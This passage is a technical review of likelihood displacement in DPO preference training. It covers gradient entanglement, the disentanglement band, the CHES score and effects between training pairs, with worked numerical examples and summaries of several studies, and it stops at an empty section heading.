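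Displacement can also occur with little data. Fisch and colleagues analysed a bag-of-words model, which has one logit per token and ignores word order and context. They set all logits to zero at the start, with no SFT, and trained the model on a single pair of equally long responses. They proved that an upper bound on the chosen response's probability never rises during training. The bound starts at 1, so the probability can still rise for a while.

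In a simple example with a vocabulary of three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, the chosen response is "a b" and the rejected one is "a c". Each DPO step raises the logit of *b* and lowers that of *c* by the same amount.

| Logits of *a*, *b*, *c* | "a b" (chosen) | "a c" (rejected) | "b b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0, 0.7, −0.7 | 0.163 | 0.041 | 0.327 |
| 0, 2.3, −2.3 | 0.081 | 0.0008 | 0.812 |
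| 0, 4.6, −4.6 | 0.010 | 0.000001 | 0.980 |

The margin grows from row to row and the loss falls, but the chosen response ends up with less than a tenth of its initial probability. The objective doesn't require this decline. If the logit of *a* rose to 4.6 along with that of *b*, the chosen response would have a probability of 0.25, with the same margin and loss as in the last row. Training doesn't reach that solution because *a* occurs once in each response and the two updates to its logit cancel.

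## How one gradient step moves both responses

The three-token example suggests that the training steps themselves may cause a decline. Each step computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased on its own. The step then changes all parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient.

Some researchers find that DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down with equal weight, but that the two pushes interfere with each other because they act on the same parameters. This interference explains the chosen response's loss of probability better than the view, held by other researchers, that DPO pushes the rejected response down harder than it pushes the chosen one up.

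### The claim that DPO pushes harder on the rejected response

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, describe the loss with two ratios. The chosen response's probability under the trained model, divided by its probability under the reference model, is $x_1$. The same ratio for the rejected response is $x_2$. The margin is then $\ln(x_1/x_2)$, and the loss for one pair is

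$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\left(1 + \left(\frac{x_2}{x_1}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Its slopes in the two ratios are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{w}{x_1}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2} = \frac{w}{x_2}, \qquad\text{where } w = \frac{\beta\, x_2^{\beta}}{x_1^{\beta}+x_2^{\beta}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m).$$

The loss falls when $x_1$ rises or $x_2$ falls, as intended, but the slope in $x_1$ is $x_2/x_1$ times as steep as the slope in $x_2$. If the chosen response is 20% more likely than under the reference model ($x_1 = 1.2$) and the rejected one is 70% less likely ($x_2 = 0.3$), the slope in $x_1$ is one quarter as steep. At $\beta = 0.1$, the slopes are −0.039 in $x_1$ and 0.155 in $x_2$.

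Feng and colleagues assume that $x_1$ is above 1 and $x_2$ is below 1, which rules out displacement. The assumption is unnecessary, because $x_2/x_1 = e^{-m}$ is below 1 whenever the margin is positive. Policies A and B in the three-response example both have a factor of one quarter, even though the chosen response gained probability under A and lost most of its probability under B.

As $x_2$ falls, the slope in $x_2$ gets steeper, which seems to push $x_2$ down even faster. Feng and colleagues conclude, without running experiments, that DPO teaches a model mostly what a bad response looks like and little about good ones.

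They also use the slopes to explain why DPO works poorly after weak SFT, because the slopes favour suppressing the rejected response if both responses start out unlikely. This explanation is less convincing, since both ratios equal 1 at the start of every run, however good the SFT was, and the slopes therefore start out equal. SFT makes a difference in their plot of the loss only because they set both reference probabilities to 1.

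Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-PROPERTIES*, develop the argument further, using slopes in the probabilities themselves. They name three properties of DPO:

- **Drastic drop:** the rejected response's probability changes much faster than the chosen one's.
- **Degradation:** DPO gradually stops improving the chosen response and only suppresses the rejected one.
- **Dispersion:** both responses lose probability, and responses outside the dataset gain it.

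As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the slope of the DPO loss with respect to that probability tends to infinity (for $\beta$ below 1), while the slope with respect to the chosen response's probability tends to zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, if an already tiny rejected probability falls by another factor of 1,000, the first slope becomes about 500 times steeper and the second roughly halves.

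Yan and colleagues illustrate this with a small neural network that picks one of ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses are used as chosen, four as rejected, and two never appear in the training pairs. Under DPO, the probability of the chosen responses rose at first and later fell, while the two unseen responses gained probability. When they trained Baichuan2, a Chinese-English language model, on maths problems, the slope for the rejected responses grew during training while the slope for the chosen ones hardly changed.

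In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a loss balanced if its slopes in the two probabilities cancel on average. They call DPO "negatively imbalanced" because its slope is steeper in the rejected response's probability. They contrast this with the reward model in RLHF, whose loss has equally steep slopes in the two rewards. They also tested Balanced-DPO, a loss that puts more weight on whichever response is likelier. A Llama 7B model trained with it on a safety dataset scored better than one trained with DPO on both helpfulness and harm (−4.13 against −1.94 for harm, where lower is better). These scores don't show whether the chosen responses kept more of their probability.

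### Equal weights on the two log-probabilities

Measuring change in log-probabilities removes the asymmetry. The slope in $\ln x_1$ is $x_1$ times the slope in $x_1$, which gives $-w$, and the same calculation for $x_2$ gives $+w$. In the example, 1.2 × 0.039 and 0.3 × 0.155 both come to 0.047. The slope in $x_2$ is steeper only because a given change is a larger share of a smaller number. For example, a drop of 0.1 removes a third of 0.3 but a twelfth of 1.2.

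Even Feng's and Yan's slopes can differ for the same model. Feng's slopes for the two responses are equal at the start of training. Yan's slope is steeper for the less likely response, which is the chosen one if the data pair an unlikely expert answer with one of the model's own mistakes. Which response has the steeper slope therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

Training doesn't adjust probabilities directly, though. It adjusts parameters, and there the two responses get the same weight. Write $g^+$ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the parameters, and $g^-$ for the rejected response's. A step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by

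$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, w\,(g^+ - g^-), \qquad w = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m).$$

As DPO widens the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, their common weight $w$ shrinks, so the gradient pushes less on both. With $\beta = 0.1$, $w$ is 0.05 at a margin of zero, 0.027 at 10, 0.012 at 20 and 0.0007 at 50.

The comparison with reward models has the same problem. Ma and colleagues compare the reward model loss's slopes with respect to rewards with the DPO loss's slopes with respect to probabilities. As a function of its implicit rewards, the DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss and is just as balanced.

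A near-zero probability for the rejected response does not by itself make the gradient in the parameters explode, though Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) argue in *InfoPO* that it does. They write the rejected response's part of the gradient as $\nabla\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$ and expect it to become extremely large as the denominator approaches zero. But the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the numerator shrinks too and the quotient is $g^-$.

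The softmax limits how large $g^-$ can get. If a token has probability $p$, the slope of its log-probability is $1 - p$ in its own logit and $-p_j$ in the logit of any other token $j$, and none of these exceeds 1 in size. If the token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the slope in its own logit grows from 0.1 to 0.9 and can't grow much further. Unlikely tokens therefore tend to have larger gradients than likely ones, but this asymmetry is bounded.

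Yan and colleagues make a similar calculation in an appendix and find that the token-level gradients of the two responses are similar in size. They maintain that the asymmetry still matters for whole responses. However, a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is the sum of these same token-level gradients, each of which is limited in size. A longer response can have a larger gradient because it has more tokens.

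Even a much stronger push on the rejected response wouldn't explain why the chosen one *loses* probability. The slope for the chosen response may be weak, but it always points upwards. Ma's simplified model makes this clear. It gives every whole response its own logit and assumes that the gradients of different logits barely overlap. A DPO step then raises the chosen response's logit and lowers the rejected one's by the same small amount $\delta$, and the softmax gives

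$$\Delta\ln\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) \approx \delta\left(1 - \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) + \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right),$$

which is never negative. Without overlap, a step on a pair can't make that pair's chosen response less likely.

Yan's own measurements also fit the runaway account poorly. Yan and colleagues trained two sizes of Baichuan2 on maths problems, using responses from different sources. In the table, "model" means the 33-billion-parameter version, which also generated the samples used for the 13-billion one. The numbers are changes in average log-probability per token, first for the smaller model and then for the larger.

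| Chosen from | Rejected from | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | −0.050, −0.003 | −0.059, −0.004 |
| Dataset | Model | +0.051, +0.158 | −0.306, −0.073 |
| Model | Qwen 7B | +0.068, +0.002 | −0.174, −0.313 |
| Dataset | Qwen 7B | +0.085, +0.057 | −0.116, −0.078 |

The chosen response lost probability only with fully on-policy pairs, where the rejected response fell least. If suppressing the rejected response caused this loss, the chosen response should have done worst where the rejected one fell fastest. The fully on-policy runs also had the best overall test scores.

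### Gradient entanglement

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their third property also depends on the chosen and rejected responses often sharing tokens and patterns, which causes the chosen response's probability to fall along with the rejected one's. Yuan and colleagues turned this idea into a formula.

The inner product $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive if parameter changes that raise one log-probability tend to raise the other. The inner product of a gradient $g$ with itself is the square of its norm, or length, written $\lVert g\rVert^2$.

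For a small step, the change in a log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters. Inserting the DPO step, with $C = \eta w$, gives

$$\Delta\ln\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) \approx C\left(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\right),$$

$$\Delta\ln\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \lVert g^-\rVert^2\right).$$

Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. The chosen response gains probability from its own gradient but loses some when the same step pushes down the rejected response, because both probabilities depend on shared parameters. The push towards the chosen response also raises the probability of the rejected one.

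Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, $C\lVert g^+ - g^-\rVert^2$. This is never negative, so to first order every step on a pair widens its margin or leaves it unchanged. The chosen response therefore can't fall while the rejected one rises, which leaves three cases:

| Inner product | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
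| Above the chosen response's squared norm | Falls | Falls further |
| Above the rejected response's squared norm | Rises further | Rises |

The inner product of the two gradients is at most the product of their norms, so it can't exceed both squared norms. A step on a pair can therefore lower the probability of the chosen response only if the rejected response has the larger gradient. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often did have the larger gradient in their experiments.

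Suppose the squared norms of the log-probability gradients are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product of the two gradients is 5. The chosen log-probability changes in proportion to 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one in proportion to 5 − 9 = −4. Both fall, but the margin grows by 3. If the inner product were 3, the chosen log-probability would rise by 1 and the rejected one would fall by 6.

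In a model with two parameters, the gradients $g^+ = (2,\,0)$ and $g^- = (2.5,\,1.66)$ have these values. The chosen response depends only on the first parameter and becomes more likely as that parameter increases. But the rejected response depends on the first parameter more strongly, so the step lowers that parameter by an amount proportional to 0.5.

The formula also applies to the three-token example, where the chosen response is "a b" and the rejected one is "a c". The last two columns leave out the factor $C$.

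| Logits of *a*, *b*, *c* | $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0, 0.7, −0.7 | 0.29 | 2.02 | 0.15 | +0.14 | −1.86 |
| 0, 2.3, −2.3 | 1.31 | 4.88 | 2.10 | −0.78 | −2.78 |
| 0, 4.6, −4.6 | 1.92 | 5.88 | 2.90 | −0.98 | −2.98 |

At first the chosen response gains as much as the rejected one loses. As *c* becomes rare, the rejected response's gradient grows and the inner product turns positive. Soon after the second row, it exceeds the chosen response's squared norm, and the chosen response's probability starts to fall. This resembles the rise and later fall in Yan's small network. But the rejected response's squared norm levels off at 6, rather than exploding, as the response's probability goes to zero.

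Entanglement also explains why SFT on the chosen responses alone made the rejected ones more likely in Tajwar's and Pang's experiments. An SFT step changes the rejected log-probability in proportion to $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$, which is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions.

The formula describes only how a step on one pair changes that pair's own log-probabilities. In a single pass through a dataset, each pair gets one such step, and most of the change in its log-probabilities comes from steps on other pairs. The effect of those steps depends on inner products between responses to different prompts. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers normally use optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the change in each parameter separately.

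The formula can also predict the wrong direction. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label tweets as positive or negative. When both responses included the same words after the label, the chosen response lost probability even though the gradient inner product was too small for the formula to predict a fall. They suspect that the first-order approximation was too loose. So the formula describes one way the chosen response can lose probability, but the measured gradients don't account for every decline.

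### Two weights on the same two directions

DPO gives $g^+$ and $g^-$ equal weight, but other losses need not. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that for any loss that depends on the model only through the two log-probabilities, the step has the form

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(d^+ g^+ - d^- g^-).$$

The model and the data determine the two directions, and the loss determines only the weights. The weight $d^+$ says how fast the loss falls as the chosen log-probability rises, and $d^-$ how fast it falls as the rejected one declines. This makes very different losses easy to compare:

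| Loss | Weight on chosen, $d^+$ | Weight on rejected, $d^-$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ |
| IPO | $2(\lambda - m)$ | $2(\lambda - m)$ |
| CPO | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m') + \lambda$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m')$ |
| DIL-BCE | $\sigma(-a^+)$ | $\sigma(a^-)$ |
| InfoPO | 1 | $x_2$ |

Here $\lambda$ is a constant that the developer sets, $m'$ is the margin without a reference model, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the two log-ratios. IPO has a target margin of $\lambda$ instead of an ever larger one, and CPO adds an SFT term. DIL-BCE treats each response separately, so its two weights can differ. If both log-ratios fall to −3, the weights are 0.95 on the chosen response and 0.05 on the rejected one, which counteracts further decline.

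Xiao and colleagues designed the InfoPO loss to prevent an exploding gradient. When they trained Mistral 7B with it, the chosen responses lost less probability than under DPO. InfoPO's weights explain this result better than its design goal does, since the gradient does not explode in the first place. The weight on the rejected response shrinks as that response becomes less likely, while the weight on the chosen response stays at 1.

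With two weights, the changes in the log-probabilities become

$$\Delta\ln\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) \approx \eta\left(d^+\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - d^-\langle g^+, g^-\rangle\right),$$

$$\Delta\ln\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) \approx \eta\left(d^+\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - d^-\lVert g^-\rVert^2\right).$$

### The disentanglement band

Chen and colleagues ask which weights let the rejected response fall without dragging the chosen one down. The answer depends on the cosine of the angle between the gradients,

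$$\rho = \frac{\langle g^+, g^-\rangle}{\lVert g^+\rVert\,\lVert g^-\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If $\rho$ is zero or negative, any positive weights will do. For positive $\rho$, replace the inner product with $\rho\lVert g^+\rVert\lVert g^-\rVert$. The chosen response then keeps or gains probability if $d^+\lVert g^+\rVert \ge \rho\, d^-\lVert g^-\rVert$, and the rejected response does not rise if $\rho\, d^+\lVert g^+\rVert \le d^-\lVert g^-\rVert$. Together, these conditions say

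$$\rho \;\le\; \frac{d^+\lVert g^+\rVert}{d^-\lVert g^-\rVert} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

This range is the disentanglement band. Below it both responses fall, and above it both rise. In the example with squared norms 4 and 9 and inner product 5, the cosine is 5/6, or 0.83, so the band runs from 0.83 to 1.2. DPO's weights are equal and cancel, leaving a ratio of 2/3, or 0.67. This is below the band, so the chosen response falls. Other weights would give different results:

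| $d^+/d^-$ | Ratio of weighted norms | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0.67 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 1.33 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 5 | 3.33 | +15 | +16 | −1 |

The last row shows that a loss can put too much weight on the chosen response. Both responses become more likely, but the rejected one gains more, so the margin shrinks. To first order, the margin never shrinks when the weights are equal.

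Because the weights cancel in DPO, $\beta$ affects how far a step moves the chosen response, but not in which direction. The same is true of the exact shape of the loss, as long as the loss depends only on the margin and still pushes the margin up. Replacing DPO with IPO therefore does not by itself keep the chosen response from losing probability.

The middle of the band is always at a ratio of 1, where the weights exactly offset the difference in gradient size. At that ratio, small fluctuations in the weights or norms are least likely to push a step outside the band. Chen's method, reward calibration, adjusts the weights during training to keep the ratio near 1.

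Chen and colleagues measured the band while training models from the Pythia, Mistral and Qwen families with up to about 7 billion parameters. The cosine was usually positive but below 1, so the band was seldom empty. DPO and IPO often lowered the probability of both responses, as expected below the band. CPO produced a fairly wide band but often drifted to its upper edge or beyond, and both responses became more likely. DIL-BCE stayed inside the band and lowered the rejected response without lowering the chosen one. Separate terms for the two responses don't guarantee this result, though. DDRO also has them, but it left the band on Pythia 2.8B and failed to both lower the rejected response and preserve the chosen one.

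These results agree with the theory, but the measurements are coarse. To save computing time, Chen and colleagues estimated the gradient norms from the model's final layer and smoothed them over many steps. On Mistral 7B, this gave a band close to the one computed from all parameters. They present the band as a way to tell which direction training favours at a given moment, not to predict a whole run.

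The band's width on a logarithmic scale is $2\lvert\ln\rho\rvert$. At a cosine of 0.5, the ratio can lie between 0.5 and 2, but at 0.99 it must be within about 1% of 1. When two responses have nearly parallel gradients, DPO can therefore lower one without lowering the other only if the gradients are almost equally large.

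## How similarity between the two responses drives the decline

A DPO step lowers the chosen response's probability if the two responses' gradients point in very similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger. Several groups think this happens mostly when the responses are similar, but they disagree about whether "similar" means having the same words, the same meaning, or similar representations inside the model. The strongest evidence is for a measure based on the model's hidden embeddings.

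### Shared tokens

Yuan and colleagues analysed two responses that differ in one token, such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". In their simplified model, training adjusts logits directly, and the two responses share the same logit parameters at each position. One DPO step then has three effects on the chosen response:

- Tokens before the difference don't change, because the two gradients are identical there and cancel.
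- The token that differs ("positive") becomes more likely.
- Tokens after the difference become less likely, provided that they were more likely after "positive" than after "negative".

Suppose "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.6 after "negative", and a single alternative token has the remaining probability in each case. The gradient of the log-probability of "sentiment" with respect to the two logits is then (0.1, −0.1) in the chosen response and (0.4, −0.4) in the rejected one. The chosen gradient's squared norm is 0.02 and the inner product of the two gradients is 0.08, so the log-probability of "sentiment" in the chosen response changes in proportion to 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06. On the same scale, the log-probability of "positive" increases by 1 if it was as likely as "negative" before the step. If 17 tokens like "sentiment" followed "positive", their combined decrease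 of 1.02 would exceed this increase, and the chosen response as a whole would lose probability.

The two gradients are parallel because both push towards the same token. The rejected one is larger because the model gave "sentiment" a lower probability after "negative". If the probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 were swapped, "sentiment" would gain 0.24 in the chosen response. Shared tokens therefore make the gradients overlap, but they don't determine whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. The condition that shared tokens are more likely after the chosen token comes from Pal and colleagues (2024). It is plausible for a maths solution, where a wrong number makes the correct next steps less likely, but less obvious for a sentiment label.

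At the token where the two responses differ, their gradients can point in partly opposite directions. If training updates only the last layer and the model spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens, including both candidates, the gradients' inner product at that token is $-\lVert h\rVert^2/M$, where $h$ is the hidden embedding. The inner product over the whole response can still be large and positive because the shared tokens outnumber the one that differs.

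Yuan and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained GPT-2 small to label tweets. The chosen response gained probability only when the two responses were the bare labels "Positive" and "Negative". It lost probability when both responses continued with "sentiment", and lost more when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The cosine similarity between the two responses' gradients was negative for the bare labels, positive for the longer responses, and higher when the responses shared more words. For individual tokens, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while the gradients for some of the shared words had a cosine similarity close to 1.

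### Responses of a single token

Shared words can't be the whole explanation, because the chosen response can lose probability even when each response is a single token. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time from Persona, a dataset of statements that the model must agree or disagree with. When "Yes" was chosen and "No" rejected, the probability Llama 3 8B gave to "Yes" fell from an average of 0.99 to 0.03 over ten prompts.

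These figures give the largest fall in probability between any two training steps, so they include falls from a peak reached during training. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to 0.27 but ended about 0.18 above its initial value, so this does not count as displacement under the formal definition. A theory of individual training steps still has to explain such falls.

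In a real network, the hidden embeddings of all contexts depend on the same weights. Razin and colleagues simplify this by treating each hidden embedding as a separate set of parameters that training can move freely, alongside the unembeddings. They also assume infinitely small steps. For responses of one token, their first theorem can be condensed to say that the chosen token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

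$$\langle W_+ - \bar W,\; W_+ - W_-\rangle \;+\; (1 - p_+ + p_-)\,\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

Here $W_+$ and $W_-$ are the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens, $p_+$ and $p_-$ are their probabilities, $\bar W$ is the probability-weighted average of all token unembeddings, and $h$ is the prompt's hidden embedding.

The second term comes from training the unembeddings and is never negative. The first comes from training $h$, which moves in the direction $W_+ - W_-$, towards the chosen unembedding and away from the rejected one. If the two unembeddings overlap strongly, moving away from the rejected one can also lower the chosen token's logit. The first term also shrinks if other likely tokens have unembeddings aligned with $W_+ - W_-$, because these tokens then take probability away from the chosen token.

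The table shows an example with three tokens and $h = (0.5,\,0.5)$. Changes are rates for a small step, up to a common factor.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | (3, 0) | (4, −3) | (0, 3) |
| Probability | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Logit change from moving $h$ | −3 | −13 | +9 |
| Logit change from moving the unembeddings | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Change in log-probability | −3.1 | −14.1 | +8.4 |

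The inner product of the chosen and rejected unembeddings is 12, which is larger than the chosen unembedding's squared norm of 9, so moving $h$ lowers the chosen logit. The margin still grows because the rejected logit falls far more.

If $h$ stays fixed, only the second term remains, and the chosen token can't lose probability. Razin and colleagues prove this for any starting probabilities, and Yuan and colleagues found the same for their evenly spread model. So in this setting, the decline depends on changes in the layers that produce the hidden embedding.

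### Responses of many tokens

With longer responses, a second route opens. In the simplified model, the two responses share a hidden embedding only up to the point where they diverge, but every position uses the same unembeddings. A correction at one position of the rejected response therefore changes the logits at every position of the chosen one. The theorem that Razin and colleagues prove for longer responses adds these terms to the chosen response's rate of change:

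$$-\sum_{k,\,k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k,\, h^-_{k'}\rangle \;+\; \sum_{k,\,k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k,\, h^+_{k'}\rangle,$$

where $h^+_k$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h^-_{k'}$ is the same for the rejected response.

Each coefficient $\alpha$ compares the corrections at two positions and lies between −2 and 2. A correction raises the logit of the next token in the response and lowers all logits in proportion to their tokens' probabilities. The coefficient is positive if the two corrections broadly agree, for example because the same token comes next at both positions. The rejected response therefore lowers the chosen response's probability most where both the hidden embeddings and the corrections are alike.

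The shared words in the sentiment example meet both conditions because the model predicts the same token from nearly the same context. At "positive" and "negative", the context is identical but the corrections conflict. For the model that spreads probability evenly, $\alpha^-$ is $-1/M$ there, which matches the inner product Yuan and colleagues found.

### The CHES score

Razin and colleagues turned their theorem for longer responses into a score for preference pairs. They kept only the terms with hidden embeddings and set every coefficient to 1, because on average more than 69% of the coefficients were positive in their models and datasets. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

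$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2, \qquad H^+ = \sum_k h^+_k, \quad H^- = \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'}.$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The formula resembles the condition for gradient entanglement but uses summed hidden embeddings instead of gradients. The score takes less compute because it needs only one forward pass over the data.

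If the chosen response's embeddings add up to (2, 0) and the rejected response's to (3, 1), the inner product of the two sums is 6 and the squared norm of the chosen sum is 4, so the score is 6 − 4 = 2. If the rejected sum were (−1, 2) instead, the score would be −2 − 4 = −6.

"Similarity" is a slightly misleading name, because two identical responses score 0 and some differing pairs score higher. For example, a chosen sum of (2, 0) and a rejected sum of (3, 1) give 6 − 4 = 2, because the rejected sum extends further in the chosen sum's direction. The score also depends on which response is chosen, so swapping the two sums changes it to 6 − 10 = −4.

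Replacing all coefficients with 1 is crude, since up to about 31% of them were negative or zero. The evidence for the score therefore comes mainly from experiments.

### How well the score predicts the decline

Razin and colleagues scored 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and the 9,691 human preference pairs in AlpacaFarm, after removing unusable ones. For each model, they took the 512 pairs with the lowest scores, the 512 with the highest, and 512 around each of the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset with DPO for one epoch (16 updates) and measured how the average log-probability of that subset's chosen responses changed.

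On UltraFeedback, the ranking of subsets by CHES score perfectly matched their ranking by change in the chosen responses' log-probability, for both Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B. Subsets with high scores showed severe displacement, while subsets with low scores made the chosen responses more likely. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, with OLMo-1B, and with IPO instead of DPO.

They ran the same test with two other measures. One was edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. Pal and colleagues had proposed that pairs with a small edit distance cause the decline, and had shown this in controlled settings. The other was the inner product of the two hidden embeddings at the end of the responses. Neither measure predicted the decline. The average log-probability of the chosen responses rose in almost every subset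 selected using these measures, and in the few where it fell, the drop was small.

This is good evidence that CHES identifies the pairs responsible for the decline. The short runs suit a theory about single steps, but they are weaker evidence about long training, because the hidden embeddings, and therefore the scores, may change considerably over a long run.

### Response length

In pairs with a high CHES score, the rejected response is often longer than the chosen one. According to Razin and colleagues, this happens because current models tend to produce hidden embeddings with positive inner products. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between the two responses' embeddings were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score.

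In the extreme case, every hidden embedding would be the same vector of length 1. A chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would then score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000, and with the lengths reversed the score would be −7,500. A length-normalised version avoids this by using the average embeddings $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ instead of the sums:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}_x(y^+, y^-) = \langle \bar h^+, \bar h^-\rangle - \lVert \bar h^+\rVert^2.$$

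In the example, this is zero for both orders.

The percentile tests used the original score, so length may explain part of that score's success. A longer rejected response tends to have the larger gradient that a fall in the chosen response's probability requires. No baseline used the difference in length alone, so it is unclear how much the embeddings add. They probably add something, because filtering by the normalised score prevented refusal rates from falling in the group's safety experiments.

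### Which kind of similarity matters

Yang and colleagues argue, citing earlier work, that similarity in meaning is an important cause, and Tajwar and colleagues also expected the decline to be less likely when the responses differ more in meaning. The one-token experiments suggest that meaning is not the deciding factor. In Gemma-2B, the chosen token's probability fell by 0.22 when "Yes" was preferred over "No", which are opposites, and by 0.21 when "No" was preferred over "Never", which are close in meaning. A likely reason is that opposites appear in similar contexts, so a model may represent them similarly.

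A more basic limitation of edit distance is that it stays the same if the chosen and rejected responses swap places, as does the inner product of the last embeddings. But a swap can turn a fall in probability into a rise, as it did for "sentiment" in the example above. Symmetric measures might identify pairs whose probabilities move together, but they can't show the direction. CHES can, because it compares the overlap with the size of the chosen response's embeddings.

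Shared words still explain the decline well for pairs that differ in only a few places, like Yuan's sentiment labels. For these pairs, edit distance and hidden embeddings give largely the same picture of how similar the responses are. The two measures can differ in a dataset such as UltraFeedback, where different models often wrote the two responses.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, used a still looser measure, flagging pairs whose log-probabilities under the reference model differ by at most 3. Dropping these pairs made little difference to DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model, the length-adjusted win rate went from 24.1% to 23.9% for Mistral 7B Instruct and from 32.6% to 32.9% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. They suggest that CHES may separate pairs better, but didn't test it. Similar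 log-probabilities are weak evidence of overlapping gradients, since two unrelated texts can be equally likely.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Llama 3 8B with DPO on three subsets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by the gap between the two responses' quality ratings. The smaller the gap, the worse the model did. They suspected displacement, but they tracked the loss, the margin and benchmark results rather than the chosen response's log-probability, so this link remains untested. A small rating gap also doesn't mean that two responses are similar, since very different answers can get the same rating.

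Pairs with a small gap may still be worth keeping. Models trained with DPO on the other pairs and then with SFT on the chosen responses from the small-gap pairs scored higher than models trained with DPO on all pairs.

### The effect of other training pairs

A pair's chosen response can also lose probability because of other pairs in the dataset. Razin and colleagues analysed this for one-token responses and datasets in which no prompt occurs twice. Take a pair with prompt $x$ and chosen token $y^+$, and another with prompt $\tilde x$, chosen token $\tilde y^+$ and rejected token $\tilde y^-$. Training on the other pair changes the log-probability of $y^+$ in proportion to $\alpha\,\langle h_x, h_{\tilde x}\rangle$, where

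$$\alpha = \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^+] - \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^-] + \pi_\theta(\tilde y^-\mid x) - \pi_\theta(\tilde y^+\mid x),$$

and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The hidden embeddings of different prompts almost always had positive inner products in their measurements, so the sign of $\alpha$ usually decides whether the other pair helps or hurts.

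Suppose the chosen token for $x$ is "No", and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.6, "Yes" 0.2 and "Never" 0.05 for that prompt. Three possible other pairs would have these effects:

| Chosen for $\tilde x$ | Rejected for $\tilde x$ | $\alpha$ | Effect on "No" for $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | "Never" | 1 + 0.05 − 0.6 = 0.45 | Rises |
| "Yes" | "No" | −1 + 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.60 | Falls |
| "Yes" | "Never" | 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15 | Falls |

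The second row is unsurprising, because one pair rewards "No" and the other penalises it. In the third row, the other pair doesn't contain "No", but training on it also makes "Yes" more likely for similar prompts, and some of that added probability comes from "No".

This may be why the chosen responses in Tajwar's toy problem gained probability with few prompts and lost it with many. But more data does not necessarily worsen the decline, because pairs like the one in the first row counteract it. CHES scores each pair separately, so it does not account for these interactions. They were present when Razin and colleagues trained on 512 pairs at a time, but sets with higher scores still had larger declines.

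## The squeezing effect of pushing down unlikely responses

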